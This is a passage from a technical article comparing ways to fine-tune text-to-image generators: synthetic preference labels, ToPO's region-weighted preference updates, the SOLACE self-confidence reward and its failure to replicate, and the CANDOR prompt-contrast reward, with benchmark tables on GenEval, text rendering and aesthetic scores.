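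*Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) argues that hand-labelled preference sets quickly become outdated. Its solution is to generate new images for the Pick-a-Pic prompts with newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and have existing models label them. This is easy to repeat, but the labels reflect the biases of the models that produced them, and the method still needs an outside scorer to build the dataset.

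### Which part of the picture won?

A preference label does not record which difference between two images decided the choice. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One image may win because the number is legible, but Diffusion-DPO spreads the credit evenly over the whole image.

ToPO needs no reward model or extra labels. It adds the same noise to both images and measures where the frozen copy's denoising errors differ. If the error at some point is 0.1 in one image and 0.4 in the other, that point gets a contrast of 0.3, whichever image won. The label still determines the direction of the update. ToPO then uses the generator's attention maps, which link words in the prompt to regions of the image, to give more weight to differences that are relevant to the prompt. It also weights the denoising timesteps.

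In a blind study with SDXL, raters preferred ToPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons. This is better evidence than most in the field because it comes from people. But the study compared two ways of using pairs on a generator from 2023, so it doesn't show much about whether pairs can still improve a current generator.

ToPO's weighting may also suit prompt-following better than aesthetics. Prompts seldom mention skin texture, film grain or the colour of the light, so ToPO may give less weight to differences in these features.

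### Rewarding what the generator can denoise

The other approach needs no preference labels at all. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho (2026) introduce SOLACE, which calculates a reward from the generator's ability to denoise its own images:

1. The generator makes 16 images for a prompt.
2. The training code adds known noise to each image, using eight noise samples at several noise levels.
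3. The generator predicts the noise, and the code calculates the mean squared error (MSE).
4. The reward is −log MSE, averaged over the noise levels, so a small error earns a high reward.
5. Flow-GRPO updates the generator using these rewards.

Kim and Cho call the reward self-confidence. They reason that a generator trained on a vast number of captioned images has learned what real pictures look like and which words go with them, so an image that fits this knowledge should be easy for it to denoise.

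An image can also be easy to denoise because it has little detail. Noise is easy to see against a plain blue sky but hard to distinguish from the stones in a picture of gravel. If the errors are 0.2 for the sky and 0.4 for the gravel, the sky gets the higher reward, 1.61 compared with 0.92, even if the prompt asked for gravel.

In extreme cases, this produces blank or textureless images. Kim and Cho saw this collapse when they trained on too many of the denoising steps or generated the training images without prompt guidance. A KL penalty alone did not prevent it, but training only on the last 60% of the steps and keeping guidance on did.

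Kim and Cho report that, with these precautions, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 0.65 to 0.71 on GenEval and from 0.61 to 0.67 on text rendering. The aesthetic score rose only from 5.36 to 5.39. In a study with 40 participants and about 3,600 responses, people generally preferred the trained version to the original for realism and appeal, and for prompt match. However, Kim and Cho acknowledge that self-confidence is not strongly aligned with human preference and cannot be used to target a chosen objective.

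### A second measurement of SOLACE

In *CANDOR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested the generators that Kim and Cho had released and found almost none of the gains in automatic scores. The table shows scores before and after SOLACE.

| Starting generator and test | Kim and Cho | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text rendering | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.63 → 0.63 |
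| The same generator trained on PickScore, GenEval | 0.54 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.72 |
| The same generator trained on PickScore, text rendering | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.68 |

The third row is the most relevant to over-optimisation. Kim and Cho present the rise from 0.54 to 0.77 as evidence that SOLACE repairs damage from an outside reward. In the second measurement there was no such damage, and SOLACE lowered the score slightly. Lee and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so a third measurement would be useful.

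To see what self-confidence rewards, they also generated 16 images for each test prompt and used compressed file size as a measure of complexity, since plain pictures compress better. Among images for the same prompt, the correlation between self-confidence and complexity was about −0.75, so plainer images tended to score higher. When one image was more correct than another, self-confidence ranked it higher in 48% of pairs on GenEval and 51% on text rendering, which is roughly chance.

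The prompt made almost no difference to the ranking. Self-confidence calculated with the prompt and without it had a correlation of 0.999.

When Lee and colleagues trained their own generator on self-confidence, its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.47 and its text-rendering score fell from 0.63 to 0.45. The average image file for the GenEval prompts shrank from 334 to 213 KiB, so the pictures did become simpler.

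### Rewarding what the prompt explains

CANDOR, their alternative, measures how much the prompt helps the generator denoise an image:

D = log MSE(no prompt) − log MSE(prompt)

The generator predicts the same noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle against a brick wall", image A shows only a plain red surface, and image B shows the bicycle and the wall.

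| Image | MSE, no prompt | MSE, prompt | Self-confidence | CANDOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.66 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

Self-confidence gives a higher reward to the plain surface because its error is lower, while CANDOR gives a higher reward to the bicycle because the prompt reduces its error by a larger proportion. If extra detail doubled both of B's errors, to 1.00 and 0.80, its CANDOR reward would still be 0.22.

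Real differences are much smaller than in this example. Lee and colleagues found that the prompt lowered the base model's typical error by only about 2%. CANDOR still ranked the more correct image higher in 60% of pairs on GenEval and 63% on text rendering, and its correlation with complexity was only 0.12 and 0.11 respectively. The reward is noisy, since it misranks about four pairs in ten, but training averages over many images.

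A generator could exploit this formula by becoming worse at denoising without a prompt, which would raise D. Lee and colleagues checked for this on a fixed set of images and found that the error without a prompt had fallen slightly.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained for 2,000 iterations with CANDOR as the only reward. The table also includes a version trained on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, before and after further training with CANDOR.

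| Training | GenEval | Text rendering | Aesthetic predictor | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.626 | 5.38 | 22.37 |
| SOLACE | 0.69 | 0.626 | 5.35 | 22.36 |
| CANDOR | 0.71 | 0.704 | 5.45 | 22.56 |
| PickScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 5.91 | 23.47 |
| PickScore, then CANDOR | 0.74 | 0.76 | 5.97 | 23.55 |

CANDOR's clearest gain is in text rendering, where it scored 0.704. Although CANDOR relies on the same contrast as prompt guidance, training seems to have done more than strengthen the guidance, because the base model scored at most 0.644 on text rendering at any of five guidance strengths. On GenEval, the base model's best score was 0.690, so CANDOR's advantage there is small.

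The training prompts also came from a text-rendering collection, which may have helped on that test. A generator trained with a program that reads the letters reached 0.92, so training with a direct check is still far more effective where one exists.

### No source of new taste

CANDOR raised the aesthetic score by only 0.07, while training on PickScore raised it by 0.53, possibly because a self-judged reward contains no new information about what people like. CANDOR strengthens the associations between words and pictures that the generator learned from its original training data. If the base model associates "portrait photo" with waxy skin, waxy skin may be easier to predict when the prompt contains those words, and CANDOR would reward it. Preference pairs and reference images can contradict such an association, but the generator's own predictions have no evident way to do so.

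However, the gap between 5.45 and 5.91 is weak evidence for this explanation, because the aesthetic predictor may share PickScore's errors and does not reliably penalise malformed objects. The PickScore-trained generator may be making better pictures or just more exaggerated ones.

An experiment by Kim and Cho shows how easily the aesthetic score can mislead. They changed SOLACE so that it reinforced images with above-average self-confidence but no longer discouraged the others. The aesthetic score rose from 5.39 to 5.80, almost as high as after PickScore training, even though the reward had added no knowledge of taste. PickScore, however, fell from 22.41 to 21.57, below the untrained generator's score.

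Lee and colleagues' main results include no human ratings, so it is unknown whether people find CANDOR's pictures more attractive or more realistic. The results rely on hand-picked sample images and eight automatic measures, none of which directly measures photorealism. The experiments also cover only one base model.

### Adding it to an outside reward

CANDOR may be more useful after training on an outside reward than as a replacement for one. Lee and colleagues took three generators that Flow-GRPO had already trained on GenEval, text rendering or PickScore, and trained them further with CANDOR as the only reward. PickScore and ImageReward scores rose for all three, and each generator largely kept the skill it had learned. The GenEval-trained generator fell from 0.94 to 0.92 on GenEval, while the text-trained one stayed at 0.92 on text rendering.

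Scores on UnifiedReward, another preference scorer, dropped for the GenEval-trained and text-trained generators, and the text-trained generator's aesthetic score fell from 5.31 to 5.24.

For the generator trained on PickScore, the second stage improved text rendering from 0.73 to 0.76 and slightly raised the aesthetic score and PickScore. This suggests that CANDOR can restore some prompt-following after preference training. There is no sign that it undoes the exaggerated colours or smooth skin that such training can cause, since the scores that tend to reward them did not fall.
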